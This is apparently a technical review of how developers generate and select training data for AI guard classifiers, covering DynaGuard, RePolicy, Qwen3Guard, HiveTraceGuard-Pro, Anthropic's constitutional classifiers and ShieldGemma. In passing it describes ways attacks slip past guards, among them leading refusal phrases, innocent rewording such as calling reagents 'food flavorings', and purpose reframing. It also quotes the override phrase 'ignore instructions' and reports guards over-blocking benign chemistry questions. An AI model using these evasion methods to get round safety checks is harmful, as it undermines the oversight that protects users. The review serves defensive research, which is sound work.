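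Accuracy is again misleading, because 154 of the 200 messages in the off-topic test were safe. The untrained Gemma model had higher accuracy than the trained one, 0.77 against 0.76, but a macro F1 of only 0.44. Another language model wrote the prompt for GPT-5.2, so a carefully edited policy might have narrowed the gap.

### Guards that read the policy at run time

To train a guard that can apply a policy it has never seen, developers have to generate policies as well as conversations. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) started with about 500 handwritten rules, such as "Do not give discounts". They used language models to expand these to 5,000, removed unclear ones by hand and combined the rest into 40,000 policies. Smaller models wrote conversations for each policy, some with users who try to talk the assistant into breaking a rule.

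Labelling is difficult because a conversation can break any of dozens of rules. Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o check each conversation against one rule at a time, which it does more reliably than checking them all at once, and marked the conversation as a violation if it broke at least one. DynaGuard then has to learn to check a conversation against the whole policy at once. Three people checked 743 of the harder training examples and agreed with 92.6 percent of the labels.

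On 543 test conversations with new rules, the eight-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 73.1 percent. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1, and Llama Guard 3, which Meta built around fixed categories, scored 13.1. Much of the model's performance comes from the variety of policies in its training data. A smaller Qwen3 model scored 33.3 when trained only on ordinary safety datasets and 75.4 when trained only on the generated policies.

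DynaGuard does less well on other kinds of policy and behaviour. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested it on records of AI agents using tools, under policies of up to 100 rules. The eight-billion-parameter version was 64.1 percent accurate there, compared with 80.1 percent on its own benchmark. Feng and colleagues' own four-billion-parameter guard was 89.3 percent accurate on their data but 71.8 percent on DynaGuard's. Some of their training data consists of "policy counterfactuals", in which the agent's behaviour stays the same but a permission or exception changes. The bank could do the same by pairing the £5,000 reply with one policy that allows personal comparisons and another that forbids them.

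Both guards need someone to supply the right policy. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to choose the policy from a library. Working in the opposite direction from BARRED, the team first had a model generate more than 20,000 agent trajectories (complete records of an agent's instructions, actions and tool results). They then grouped the trajectories by type of operation, wrote policies for the groups and paired each trajectory with the policy that applied. During training, they shuffled the policies and added irrelevant and fake ones so that the guard could not memorise policy names or positions.

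RePolicy averaged an F1 of 88.2 percent for unsafe behaviour across six benchmarks, compared with 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76.5 for DynaGuard. One benchmark contains only unsafe behaviour, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on it. The method also assumes that the library holds a suitable policy, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real policies may be missing, overlapping or out of date.

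### Training the rules in or supplying them each time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in writing about the supplied policy before it gives a verdict, so the bank could change its rules without the new examples and retraining that BARRED or Fence would require. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* also advises developers to write policies that send unclear cases to a person, which would suit the £5,000 question. A classifier trained only on "violates" and "complies" can't flag unclear cases unless the developer treats middling scores as doubtful.

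This flexibility means each check takes more compute. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token, according to OpenAI's model page *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. That is close to the size of BARRED's smallest classifier in the table, but gpt-oss-safeguard also has to read the policy and write out its reasoning for every message. The larger version needs an H100, a data-centre GPU. Lakara and colleagues trained their classifiers on a Tesla T4, which is much older and weaker. OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which content its own internal version should examine. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of its total compute in some recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. DynaGuard can avoid most of this extra compute by skipping the reasoning, which lowers its F1 on its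 own benchmark by only 0.6 points.

Long policies are a problem for guards that read them at run time. The user guide recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens and warns that adding more policies reduces accuracy slightly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test with several policies at once, which counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. The 120b model scored 46.3 percent, the 20b model 43.6 percent, and GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2 percent.

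BARRED's three-billion-parameter classifiers matched or beat the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model on all four human-labelled tests. They were trained on 1,000 generated examples per task, whereas OpenAI had in mind tens of thousands of labelled samples for a dedicated classifier. But each BARRED classifier handles a single task, and the two customer-service tests cover one rule each. A bank with eighty rules would need many such classifiers, or one trained on a far larger dataset, an approach nobody has yet shown to work as well. The bank could also start with a guard that reads the policy at run time. OpenAI recommends running a draft policy through gpt-oss-safeguard to find vague definitions and borderline cases, and the bank could fix these before generating training data.

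## Which models write the harmful examples

Almost any model will write a reply that breaks a bank's rule against giving financial advice, but many will refuse to write malware or encourage self-harm because of their safety training. The developer then gets too few harmful examples and many refusals, which would mislead the classifier if the developer left them in the data labelled "harmful".

Developers can filter the refusals out, as Anthropic does, or label every reply after the model has written it. Labelling afterwards can catch refusals that are themselves harmful. In the policy for the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues counted any reply to a person who hinted at harming themselves as unsafe unless it linked to health resources, even if the reply was supportive, so a bare "I can't help with that" would be unsafe. Guard models can also come to rely too heavily on the wording of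 refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that a refusal phrase at the start of a harmful reply made all seven guard models tested pass some replies they had otherwise flagged.

### Generators with little or no refusal training

Anthropic uses a helpful-only model to write the queries and outputs, as well as the attacks for automated red teaming. Sharma and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the training data, but their evaluations used reference answers from a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that their bug-bounty classifiers protected. Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or drift off topic, so the team filters their output. It does not report how much it removes.

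A helpful-only version of a leading model is normally available only to the company that trained it. Base models are easier to get, and several companies publish theirs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains that Qwen's team used base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base for unsafe replies because safety-trained models rarely produce them. People, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models supplied other replies. About 700,000 of the 1.19 million training samples (58.8 percent) are replies, but the report does not give the base models' share. Other Qwen models labelled the data afterwards, so a refusal from a base model could stay in the dataset as a safe example.

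Base models also refuse unsafe prompts. In a test from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the open base model Olmo-3-7B-Base responded to 200 unsafe prompts eight times each. It refused 56.3 percent of the time and gave a harmful reply 27.3 percent of the time. The harmful replies include some that only began to comply or repeated the request, so developers could use less than 27.3 percent of the output. Qwen's base model is about ten times larger and from an earlier generation, so it may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that developers who switch to a base model need to filter its output.

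For the first Llama Guard, Meta had an internal Llama checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) answer prompts from a public Anthropic dataset. Some replies cooperated and others refused. Inan and colleagues do not describe how Meta trained the checkpoint or how often it refused, but Meta's in-house red team judged 7,447 of the 13,997 replies unsafe. The team judged only 6,769 of the prompts unsafe, so at least 678 of the unsafe replies answered prompts it considered safe. The mixture is useful for training because the classifier sees harmful prompts followed by safe replies, so it cannot judge a reply from its prompt alone.

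Teams outside the large companies can download models released with few restrictions. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) describes a benchmark for testing guard models, not a training set, but the team faced the same obstacle. They used Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition to write 380 harmful prompts and the replies to all 1,300 prompts in their response-classification set. An uncensored variant of another open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote scenarios for some of the jailbreaks.

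They checked the prompts much more closely than the replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the best 40 generated prompts in each category, people chose 30 of those for most categories, and two authors approved every prompt in the final set. One author read 200 of the 1,000 harmful replies. People could check an even smaller share of a training set a thousand times larger.

### Many generators instead of one

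A single generator tends to repeat certain phrasings, so a classifier trained on its output may miss the same request worded differently. Qwen's team tried to get more varied prompts by listing keywords for each category and requesting prompts that contained each one. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, used 74 open models. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes the resulting guard for AI agents, which detects threats such as prompt injection, malicious code and leaked passwords. It leaves violence, pornography and similar content to other guards.

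Ant's taxonomy has 160 kinds of risky request and 25 kinds of risky reply. Each of the 74 generators receives the definition of every risk and writes pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless but similar. For requests alone, this takes 11,840 generation prompts (74 × 160). The generators are mostly chat and reasoning models, not base or helpful-only ones. Some did not produce a valid risky example for every risk, but with so many generators, others can usually supply the missing examples.

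The filter compares two labels for each example. One comes from the generator's instruction, and the other from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which reads the finished example and reasons about its risks. The software discards the example if the labels disagree. This should remove cases where the generator refused to write an attack, since the second model would find no risk in a refusal. The software also removes near-duplicates and outputs that only repeat the instructions.

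In a second round, the team takes at most one risky example for each combination of generator and risk, and shows these to the generators to guide them in writing more. The team keeps about 1,000 of the new examples per risk, balanced across generators. After translation into 132 languages and a final check by a larger Qwen model, the dataset has 935,405 requests and 274,034 replies.

Thirty of the 74 generators are Qwen models, so even an equal split between generators would give Qwen about 41 percent of the data. Both models that check the labels are Qwen models from the same list, and the guard starts from a Qwen base model. If Qwen models make the same mistakes about what counts as an attack, the two-label filter will often miss them. The balancing also applies only to the second round. In the first round there was no limit on how many pairs each generator wrote, and the paper does not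 break down the final data by generator.

Ant also did not test whether 74 generators work better than one, or than five from different companies. Its ablation on training data compares the two rounds of generation. Models trained on either round alone scored within about two F1 points of models trained on both.

The largest version of the guard has an F1 of 96.95 percent on Ant's own test of risky requests, 12.2 points above the best competing guard. On a test that the team adapted from five public datasets, its F1 is 91.29 percent and its lead is 6.6 points. Ant built its own test with the same pipeline as the training data, though with different instructions to the generators, and the paper acknowledges that the shared pipeline may inflate the results. The smaller lead is therefore the better guide to how well the variety in the training data carries over to attacks from other sources,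 although that test also relies on language models for its translations and labels.

### Resemblance to real harmful replies

An output classifier has to recognise what the deployed model writes when an attack succeeds, which may be quite different from what a helpful-only model writes in answer to a plain question. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of their bug-bounty attacks on Claude with no classifiers in place. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer to the plain question. The safety-trained model met this standard on about 14 percent of attacks, and the helpful-only model on only about 16 percent.

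So refusals explain little of the lost detail. Sharma and colleagues think the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, which made the answers less useful. Harmful examples written in answer to plain questions are therefore probably more explicit than much of what a classifier will screen. This difference may not matter when an attack makes the main model ramble, since incoherent replies may be easy to spot. Competent replies in innocent wording, such as those that call chemical reagents "food flavorings", are harder to spot, and a generator is unlikely to write them unless a developer asks for them.

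The generator can also reveal the label. If base models write most of the unsafe replies and instruction-tuned models write most of the safe ones, as could happen in Qwen's pipeline, a classifier might learn to recognise base-model prose. The replies from people and reasoning models should make this shortcut less reliable. Anthropic and Ant reduce the risk by having the same model write both harmful and harmless examples, although Anthropic also collected extra benign text from contractors, who wrote no harmful counterpart.

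Waibl and colleagues worried that, in testing, a guard might recognise traces of the generator rather than the harm. They had a second open model, Dolphin 2.2 70B, paraphrase the generated text, and deliberately left that model out of the systems they tested. The paraphrasing sometimes changed the exact meaning of a reply. It also removed hedges and warnings, which made some replies more plainly harmful and perhaps easier to detect.

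### Technical accuracy

A generated reply can be harmful in intent and wrong in its facts. Waibl and colleagues did not check whether the dangerous claims in their data were true, such as the stated lethal dose of a medicine, because they lacked the expertise. They also argue that a guard's task is to recognise harmful intent and content, not to check facts. Ant similarly tells its generators that a request expressing a harmful aim counts as risky even if the plan is absurd or could not work.

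Using technically inaccurate examples is reasonable for prompt classification, since a person who asks for help with an unworkable attack is still asking for help with an attack. The case is weaker for classifying replies about weapons. Anthropic's constitution allows vague information about chemical weapons, so the boundary between allowed and harmful replies depends on technical detail. If a generator's "detailed" answers are wrong but sound confident, the classifier may learn to react to a technical tone.

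To judge how detailed replies were, Sharma and colleagues had a model build a scoring guide for each test question from the points that commonly appeared in helpful-only answers. A high score therefore shows only that a reply agrees with the helpful-only model, which may itself be mistaken. They also concede that the guides sometimes fail to separate general information from actionable instructions. Experts could check the training examples instead, but a dataset of expert-confirmed weapons instructions would be far more dangerous to keep.

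### Licences and storage

Many model licences forbid developers to train other models on the output, as IBM's researchers found. Anthropic and Meta avoided this problem by using their own models to write harmful replies, and Qwen's team avoided it by using its own base models. Ant used 74 models from many companies, whose terms may differ, but it names them all, so anyone repeating the method can look up the licences. A fine-tuned model can also be subject to the terms of the model it was built on. Dolphin 2.2 70B is built on Meta's Llama 2, so a developer who wanted to train a guard on its replies in BELLS-O would need to check Meta's conditions too.

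Waibl and colleagues are the most explicit about who can see the harmful text. They released their four datasets under gated access, so users have to request them, and they consider the set of replies the most sensitive because it contains harmful answers as well as harmful requests. For ethical reasons, they wrote no prompts about harm to minors by hand and filled that category with more generated ones. HaloGuard's developers published more than a million examples, all of them prompts, which generally contain less dangerous information than answers.

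For its bug bounty, Anthropic chose questions whose answers would not be hazardous. The sections on data generation in the Anthropic, Qwen, Meta and Ant papers do not say who could use the generators, who could read the harmful text or how long the teams kept it. The companies may have rules on access and retention and describe them elsewhere.

The need for such rules depends on the generator. Anyone can already download Dolphin or Qwen's base models, so a developer who keeps a copy adds little risk. A helpful-only version of a leading model poses more risk because a person who stole it would not need a jailbreak. The generated replies need protection too, especially if the generator was capable enough to get the details right.

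## Benign and borderline examples

A guard model's errors depend as much on its benign training examples as on its harmful ones. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on generated harmful text about chemical weapons and random harmless conversations. If "nerve agent" appears in 400 of the harmful examples and only 2 of the harmless ones, flagging every text with that phrase is right 99.5 percent of the time. The classifier can do well in training by reacting to the phrase, but it will then block a history student's question about when countries banned nerve agents. If the developer adds 400 harmless examples that mention nerve agents, known as hard negatives, the phrase predicts harm only about half the time, and the classifier has to rely on other features of the text.

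Language models trained to resist prompt injection can learn to reject harmless text that resembles an attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) points out that training never penalises this error if the data lacks harmless examples that look like attacks. According to *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), phrases such as "ignore instructions" are common in the attack samples and rare in the benign ones. A model that has learned to look for these phrases also misses attacks that avoid them.

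### What a pair of examples teaches

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen's team paired the unsafe prompt "How to make a bomb" with a generated safe prompt, "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat verbs like "make" as unsafe. The pair removes that cue, but "bomb" still appears only in the unsafe prompt, so a classifier that flags every mention of bombs gets both examples right.

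Other safe partners remove other cues. The last two in this table are invented.

| Safe partner for "How to make a bomb" | What the two prompts share | What still separates them |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | "How to make a" | The word "bomb" and the topic |
| How do police dispose of a bomb? | The word "bomb" and the topic | The kind of request |
| How to make a bath bomb | "How to make a" and the word "bomb" | The thing being made |

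A classifier trained on all three pairs can't rely on "make", on "bomb", or on the two together. It could still memorise the word "bath", so developers need many pairs on each topic.

Pairing safe and unsafe prompts on the same topic matters more when a developer generates the unsafe prompts from keywords. For explosives, Qwen's team required prompts to include words such as "TNT" and "black powder", so a classifier can learn to associate those words with the unsafe label unless safe prompts use them too. The team does not describe generating safe prompts to match, though its other data may include some.

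*HaloGuard 1.0* traces the idea of paired examples to 2020 research on text classification, in which Kaushik and colleagues rewrote documents to reverse the correct label while keeping most of the words. Classifiers trained on the originals failed on the rewritten versions, and vice versa. HaloGuard's pairs cover every harmful subcategory, and the benign prompt in each pair has a plausible context such as teaching, journalism or medicine. The developers add ordinary benign prompts separately because a guard can also misjudge text unrelated to harmful topics. Their smaller model wrongly flagged an average of 4.3 percent of benign prompts on seven benchmarks and missed 9.5 percent of harmful ones. Those figures reflect the whole pipeline, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed.

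### Same-topic pairs in HiveTraceGuard-Pro

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a small guard model for Russian and English, with 0.6 billion parameters. They paired harmful training examples with benign ones from the same domain where possible. Their Russian test sets also pair harmful topics with related benign ones, such as drugs with pharmacology and fascism with the history of fascism, so a guard that only recognises the topic will do badly on them.

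Most of the 464,092 training examples come from existing datasets or altered versions of them. The team generated 4,700 contrastive examples with an uncensored Qwen model, deciding each label before the model wrote the text. An automatic validator then checked each text without relying on the intended label and rejected any that didn't match it, including refusals where the team had asked for harmful text. People revised the rejected examples and ran them through the validator again.

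The team also disguised both harmful and benign examples, using methods such as symbol insertion and typing Russian on an English keyboard layout. If only harmful examples had contained such text, the guard could have learned that odd spelling means harm. In one development round, the team stopped disguising the assistant's replies, and the guard became worse on seven of eight kinds of disguised benign text. Disguise still causes errors in the released model, which wrongly flags 5.3 percent of 450 benign requests in their original form and 26.2 percent when they are in the wrong keyboard layout.

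In an earlier round, false positives on benign English text fell from 59.1 to 15.3 percent when a new mix of sources and pairs was used. Changing the threshold had not helped, which suggests that the old classifier was ranking benign text above harmful text. But the new mix changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the pairs alone.

Pairing worked better on some topics than on others. On the Russian category tests, the released guard flagged 37.3 percent of safe replies about cybercrime and 29.1 percent of those about weapons, but only 2.7 percent of those about drugs. On a test set that the team left unused until the model was final, the guard flagged 40 of 71 safe replies, including 22 of the 40 refusals. Oblakov and colleagues think these replies, which continue role-play scenes from jailbreak attempts, may differ too much from the training data. The test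 also gave the guard each reply without its prompt. The guard may have learned to separate pharmacology from drug dealing but not to recognise a harmless reply in an unfamiliar style.

### Why benign data helps catch attacks

Benign data can also increase the number of attacks a guard catches, because developers usually choose a threshold that keeps false positives below a limit. If harmless prompts get high scores, the threshold has to be high too, and more attacks fall below it.

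In this invented example, the developer can accept one false positive among ten benign prompts. The classifier flags a prompt if its score is at or above the threshold.

| | Without hard negatives | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Seven everyday benign prompts | All below 0.10 | All below 0.10 |
| Three benign chemistry prompts | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.10 |
| Five harmful prompts | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.93, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45, 0.20 |
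| Threshold | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Harmful prompts caught | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Hard negatives lower the score of every harmful prompt here, but they lower the benign chemistry scores more. The developer can therefore use a lower threshold and catch two more attacks with the same number of false positives.

The benefit is visible only if the developer calibrates on difficult benign prompts. If the developer calibrated on just the seven everyday prompts, a threshold of 0.10 would produce no false positives and catch all five attacks with either classifier. But once deployed, both classifiers would block all three chemistry questions.

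Sharma and colleagues tested combinations of input and output classifier thresholds for Anthropic's chemical-weapons system and chose the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits. On multi-turn WildChat conversations, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the unguarded model's false-positive rate. On single-turn WildChat queries, the whole system's false-positive rate could not exceed 5 percent. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the increase could not exceed 5 points.

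The team then trained classifiers without the data generated from the harmless constitution, but kept the fixed pool of benign text. Including the generated data improved robustness by over 40 percent. Sharma and colleagues think it probably helped the classifiers recognise the harmless queries used to set the thresholds, which is the effect shown in the table.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed one group of benign categories at a time: harmless chemistry, harmful non-chemistry or harmless non-chemistry. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no one group mattered most for both. Harmful non-chemistry, such as phishing scams, teaches a chemical-weapons classifier not to flag text for harmful intent alone. It is less obvious why gardening advice or game theory should help when the benign pool already contains ordinary text. These examples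 may make the classifier less likely to treat generated text as a sign of harm, but the researchers did not test this. Removing a group also reduced the amount of benign data, so the experiments don't separate the value of particular subjects from the value of having more examples.

Qwen's team found that raising the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples from 1:1 to 2:1 made its guard pass some borderline items it had previously flagged. If the added examples lower all harm scores by a similar amount, a developer could get the same result by raising the threshold. For the guard to catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate, the added examples have to lower the scores of benign items relative to those of harmful ones.

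### Chemistry questions that Anthropic's classifiers still blocked

The finished chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05 percent of those in GPQA, which are graduate-level. At equal robustness, larger classifiers generally wrongly flagged fewer of these questions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the high rate on GPQA is mainly due to the classifiers' limited ability to understand difficult technical text, and they expect it to fall as models improve.

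The harmless constitution may also be part of the cause. Its chemistry entries mostly concern household products, industry and school lessons, such as "Explaining high-school level chemistry lab protocols", and none explicitly covers graduate-level synthesis. A larger model may be better at generalising from school chemistry to harder material, so the improvement with size is consistent with both explanations. Training the same classifier with added graduate-level categories would help distinguish between them.

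The effect on ordinary chemistry conversations was smaller. The team selected 1,000 from WildChat, half of them single-turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6 percent of them without the classifiers, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent, about nine times the 0.38 points they added on general traffic. But the selection prompt covered any conversation seeking chemistry information, harmless or not, and listed acquiring chemicals as a relevant subject, so some of the blocks may have been correct.

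In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false positives with a feedback loop. They identified subjects that one version of the classifier tended to block wrongly, added them to the harmless constitution and retrained. If the guard in the earlier school example kept blocking pupils who asked why an essay had lost marks, the developer could add "explaining marks and feedback" as a harmless category, generate examples and train a new version.

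The loop can only correct mistakes that somebody has noticed, and some, like the nuclear classifier's false alarms over Middle East news, appear only once the classifier is in use. The developer also has to rerun the attack tests after each round, because adding a new category of harmless examples might teach the classifier to pass harmful requests on the same subject.

### False alarms in newer guards

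Researchers have continued to find that guards react to suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests several guards on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.77 percent of prompts with one such word and 10.62 percent of those with three. Between the same two groups, Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0 to 3.54 percent and Llama Guard 4's from 0 to 2.65 percent. The groups are small, and Qwen3Guard's 3.54 percent is only four prompts.

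ShieldGemma flagged none of them, but a low false-positive rate is of little use if a guard also misses attacks. In the Qwen team's tests on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, two versions of ShieldGemma had F1 scores of 57.3 and 60.6, while every version of Qwen3Guard scored above 96.

Results also vary widely between benchmarks. XSTest contains harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.80 percent on XSTest for its guard, Arbiter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that had a lower rate than Arbiter on XSTest but flagged 9.05 percent of the benign prompts in another set, WildJailbreak.

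Oblakov and colleagues compared 35 guards and found a median false-positive rate of 10.0 percent on XSTest and 58.3 percent on the hard part of OR-Bench. A developer who tested only on XSTest could conclude that over-refusal was nearly solved. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 35.6 percent of the benign XSTest prompts, despite its same-topic pairs.

The team tried to correct this with another round of training aimed at over-refusal. The false positive rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 61 to 20 percent, but the guard missed 11.6 percent of disguised harmful prompts, up from 9.7 percent. The team did not release this version because it had decided to reject any that got worse on its held-out tests. A developer whose users rarely disguise harmful requests might reasonably have chosen it.

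### Benign examples that are really harmful

Hard negatives can also weaken a guard if their labels are wrong. Suppose the school's developer asks a model for benign requests close to "writing graded work", and it writes a request for a "sample" answer to the exact essay question the pupil was assigned. Labeled "benign", this example teaches the guard to pass requests it should block. Changing the threshold won't fix this if those requests now score lower than harmless ones.

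Anthropic had this difficulty with its benign conversations from automated red teaming. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to keep such queries away from the classification boundary. Developers can follow this advice and still use hard negatives, because a prompt can resemble a harmful one in wording while asking for something clearly different, as a question about purifying natural gas does.

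HaloGuard's method allows pairs that change only the user's stated purpose, and these are riskier. A journalist who asks how police trace illegal weapons wants different information from someone trying to buy one. But if both prompts request the same instructions and only one mentions journalism, the guard may learn to label a prompt benign because of a claim that any attacker can make. Reframing a harmful request is already a standard jailbreak method. For dangerous technical information, a safer pair changes both the request and the stated reason.

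Labelling errors in benchmarks make a guard's mistakes harder to measure. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports cases in which its guard was arguably right to flag a prompt labelled "safe". It also reports harmless prompts labelled harmful, including a figurative one about wiping out the competition. A developer who treated every disagreement with the benchmark as the guard's error could add harmful prompts to the next round's benign training data.

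## Choosing which generated examples people label: ShieldGemma

People can label generated text to avoid wrong labels, but a model can write far more text than they can read. For the first ShieldGemma, released in 2024, Google assembled 134,000 examples, most of them generated, and used an algorithm to choose 15,000 for human raters to label.

### From four harm types to 134,000 candidates

The generator followed AART (AI-assisted red teaming), which Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) designed to write test prompts for new products, not training data. A developer uses a language model to list harmful topics, text formats and places, then edits the lists and decides how many prompts to request for each entry. A model then writes prompts that combine entries from different lists. In the published demonstration, the model also had to explain why each prompt was harmful and how it suited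 the region.

Google's team used this method for hate speech, dangerous content, sexually explicit content and harassment, in English only. The team used its Gemini language models to list topics, subtopics and uses such as emails and tweets. One combination was the topic "chef", the subtopic "stereotype", the use "report", the harm type "hate speech" and the locale "UK". The generator turned this into a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Chefs are not a protected group, so the request arguably isn't hate speech under Google's policy, and a label copied from the instruction would then be wrong. The team expected such cases and had people label the examples.

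The team then expanded the data using a critic model, which read a batch of examples and suggested how to make them more varied in wording and meaning. A generator wrote a new example from the batch and the suggestions. The team used the same process to make examples more difficult. Finally, it added conversations from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, keeping only the user's first message from half of them and the first message and reply from the other half.

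| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| AART prompts | 50,000 |
| AART prompt-response pairs | 50,000 |
| Critic-led expansion for variety | 10,000 |
| Critic-led expansion for difficulty | 10,000 |
| HH-RLHF | 14,000 |
| Total | 134,000 |

The ShieldGemma team spread the AART examples evenly over topics, uses and harm types. But balanced instructions do not always produce balanced text. Radharapu and colleagues' demonstration produced 3,269 prompts, and five regions accounted for 53.4 percent of the region mentions. How-to guides made up 5 percent of the prompts, while 13 other formats appeared only once each. The researchers read a sample of 120 prompts and found that 96.7 percent referred to the intended region but only 85 percent used one of the requested formats sensibly.

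### Cluster-margin selection, step by step

Three raters judged each selected example, so labelling all 134,000 would have taken 402,000 judgments. Labelling 15,000 took 45,000. The team wanted to leave out near-duplicates and examples that its base model could already classify with confidence. It adapted cluster-margin, an active-learning method from *Batch Active Learning at Scale* (Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2021), which works in five steps here:

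1. BERT, an older text encoder, turns each example into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together.
2. A clustering algorithm groups nearby examples. The usual version starts with every example on its own and keeps merging the two closest groups until the remaining groups are too far apart.
3. Gemma 1, an earlier generation of the model that Google later fine-tuned, estimates the probability *p* that the example violates any of the policies. The margin is |*p* − 0.5|, so a small margin means an uncertain model.
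4. The software keeps the examples with the smallest margins, plus 10 percent of the high-margin examples in case the model is confidently wrong.
5. It draws from the clusters in turn until it has enough examples.

The original method defines the margin as the gap between the two highest class probabilities. With two classes, that gap is |*p* − (1 − *p*)|, or 2|*p* − 0.5|, so both definitions rank examples in the same order.

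Here are eight invented requests in three clusters.

| Cluster | Request | *p* | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | An angry letter about my neighbour's barking dog | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Neighbours | A furious letter about my neighbour's noisy dog | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Neighbours | A letter to scare my neighbour into moving out | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Neighbours | A thank-you card for my neighbour | 0.03 | 0.47 |
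| Workplace | A report on why head chefs are bad-tempered | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Workplace | A speech that mocks a colleague's stammer | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Workplace | A joke telling a foreign colleague to go home | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Fireworks | How to store fireworks in a flat | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Suppose the developer can have people label only four requests. The developer starts with the five requests that have the smallest margins, which are the two dog letters, the threatening letter, the chef report and the fireworks question. Ten percent of the other three requests is less than one, so say the software keeps one at random, the stammer speech.

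Citovsky and colleagues draw from the smallest cluster first because its examples come from sparse areas of the data. The software therefore picks the fireworks question, then one of the two remaining workplace requests, then one of the three letters. The fireworks cluster is now empty, so the fourth pick is the other workplace request. The raters receive the fireworks question, the chef report, the stammer speech and one letter. If the software had used margins alone, the raters would have received the chef report and three letters, two of them almost identical.

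However, spreading the labels can leave a clear violation unlabeled. The threatening letter breaks a rule against harassment far more clearly than the dog letters do, but it has only a one-in-three chance of being selected.

### Confident errors and missing harms

The joke about the foreign colleague never reaches the raters. Gemma's score of 0.08 is confident but wrong, perhaps because the request contains no slur or threat, and the random draw did not select the joke. In a large pool, keeping 10 percent of the confident cases will catch a common mistake. If Gemma gives confident but wrong scores to 1,000 similar jokes, this step keeps about 100 of them. But if only five such jokes exist, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that it keeps none, and the draw from the clusters may then drop any it does keep.

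OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier also made confident errors. Staff looked for failures by hand before each release and found that the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. Selecting examples by uncertainty alone would miss such text. Markov and colleagues also labelled some high-scoring messages, which can reveal false alarms like these, and some random ones. Only the random sample could include a harmful message that the classifier scored as clearly safe.

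No selection method can select examples of a harm that is missing from the pool. ShieldGemma's policy covers six harm types, but the team generated data for only four, leaving out violence and obscenity. Among the 4,500 labelled examples reserved for testing, raters marked 895 as hate speech, which the team had targeted, but only 70 as violence and 40 as obscenity. The team reports results by category only for the four targeted types. Radharapu and colleagues similarly warn that model-written prompts can miss new forms of attack, such as jailbreaks that nobody has listed yet.

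The test examples came from the same pool and the same selection as the 10,500 training examples, so they share any gaps. The test therefore doesn't measure how well ShieldGemma detects harms that the generator never wrote about. The test set also has a higher proportion of uncertain cases than the whole pool, so error rates on it aren't estimates of error rates on ordinary generated text, let alone real traffic.

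### Evidence that the method saves labels

Citovsky and colleagues tested cluster-margin on about nine million photographs. To reach the same precision as margin sampling alone, it needed 37 percent as many labels when they selected a million at a time, and 71 percent as many when they selected 100,000 at a time. It also beat margin sampling on two of three small image datasets and matched it on the third, in batches of 5,000.

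Cluster-margin's advantage may disappear in smaller batches. *Is margin all you need?* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared active-learning methods on 69 tabular datasets, selecting between 10 and 200 examples at a time and retraining after each batch. Plain margin sampling matched or beat the alternatives, including cluster-margin, in almost every setting. This is compatible with cluster-margin's advantage in large batches, because a small batch has less room for duplicates and retraining updates which examples the model is uncertain about. Google's batch of 15,000 examples was much larger, which favours clustering, but the ShieldGemma team did not report a comparison with margin sampling or random selection.

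Markov and colleagues did run such a comparison for a safety classifier, but on production messages. They started with 6,000 labelled public examples and, in each of three rounds, chose about 2,000 more from 500,000 messages. Active learning improved the classifier more than random selection did in all eight categories. Selecting for diversity would have taken too much computation, so they did not try it.

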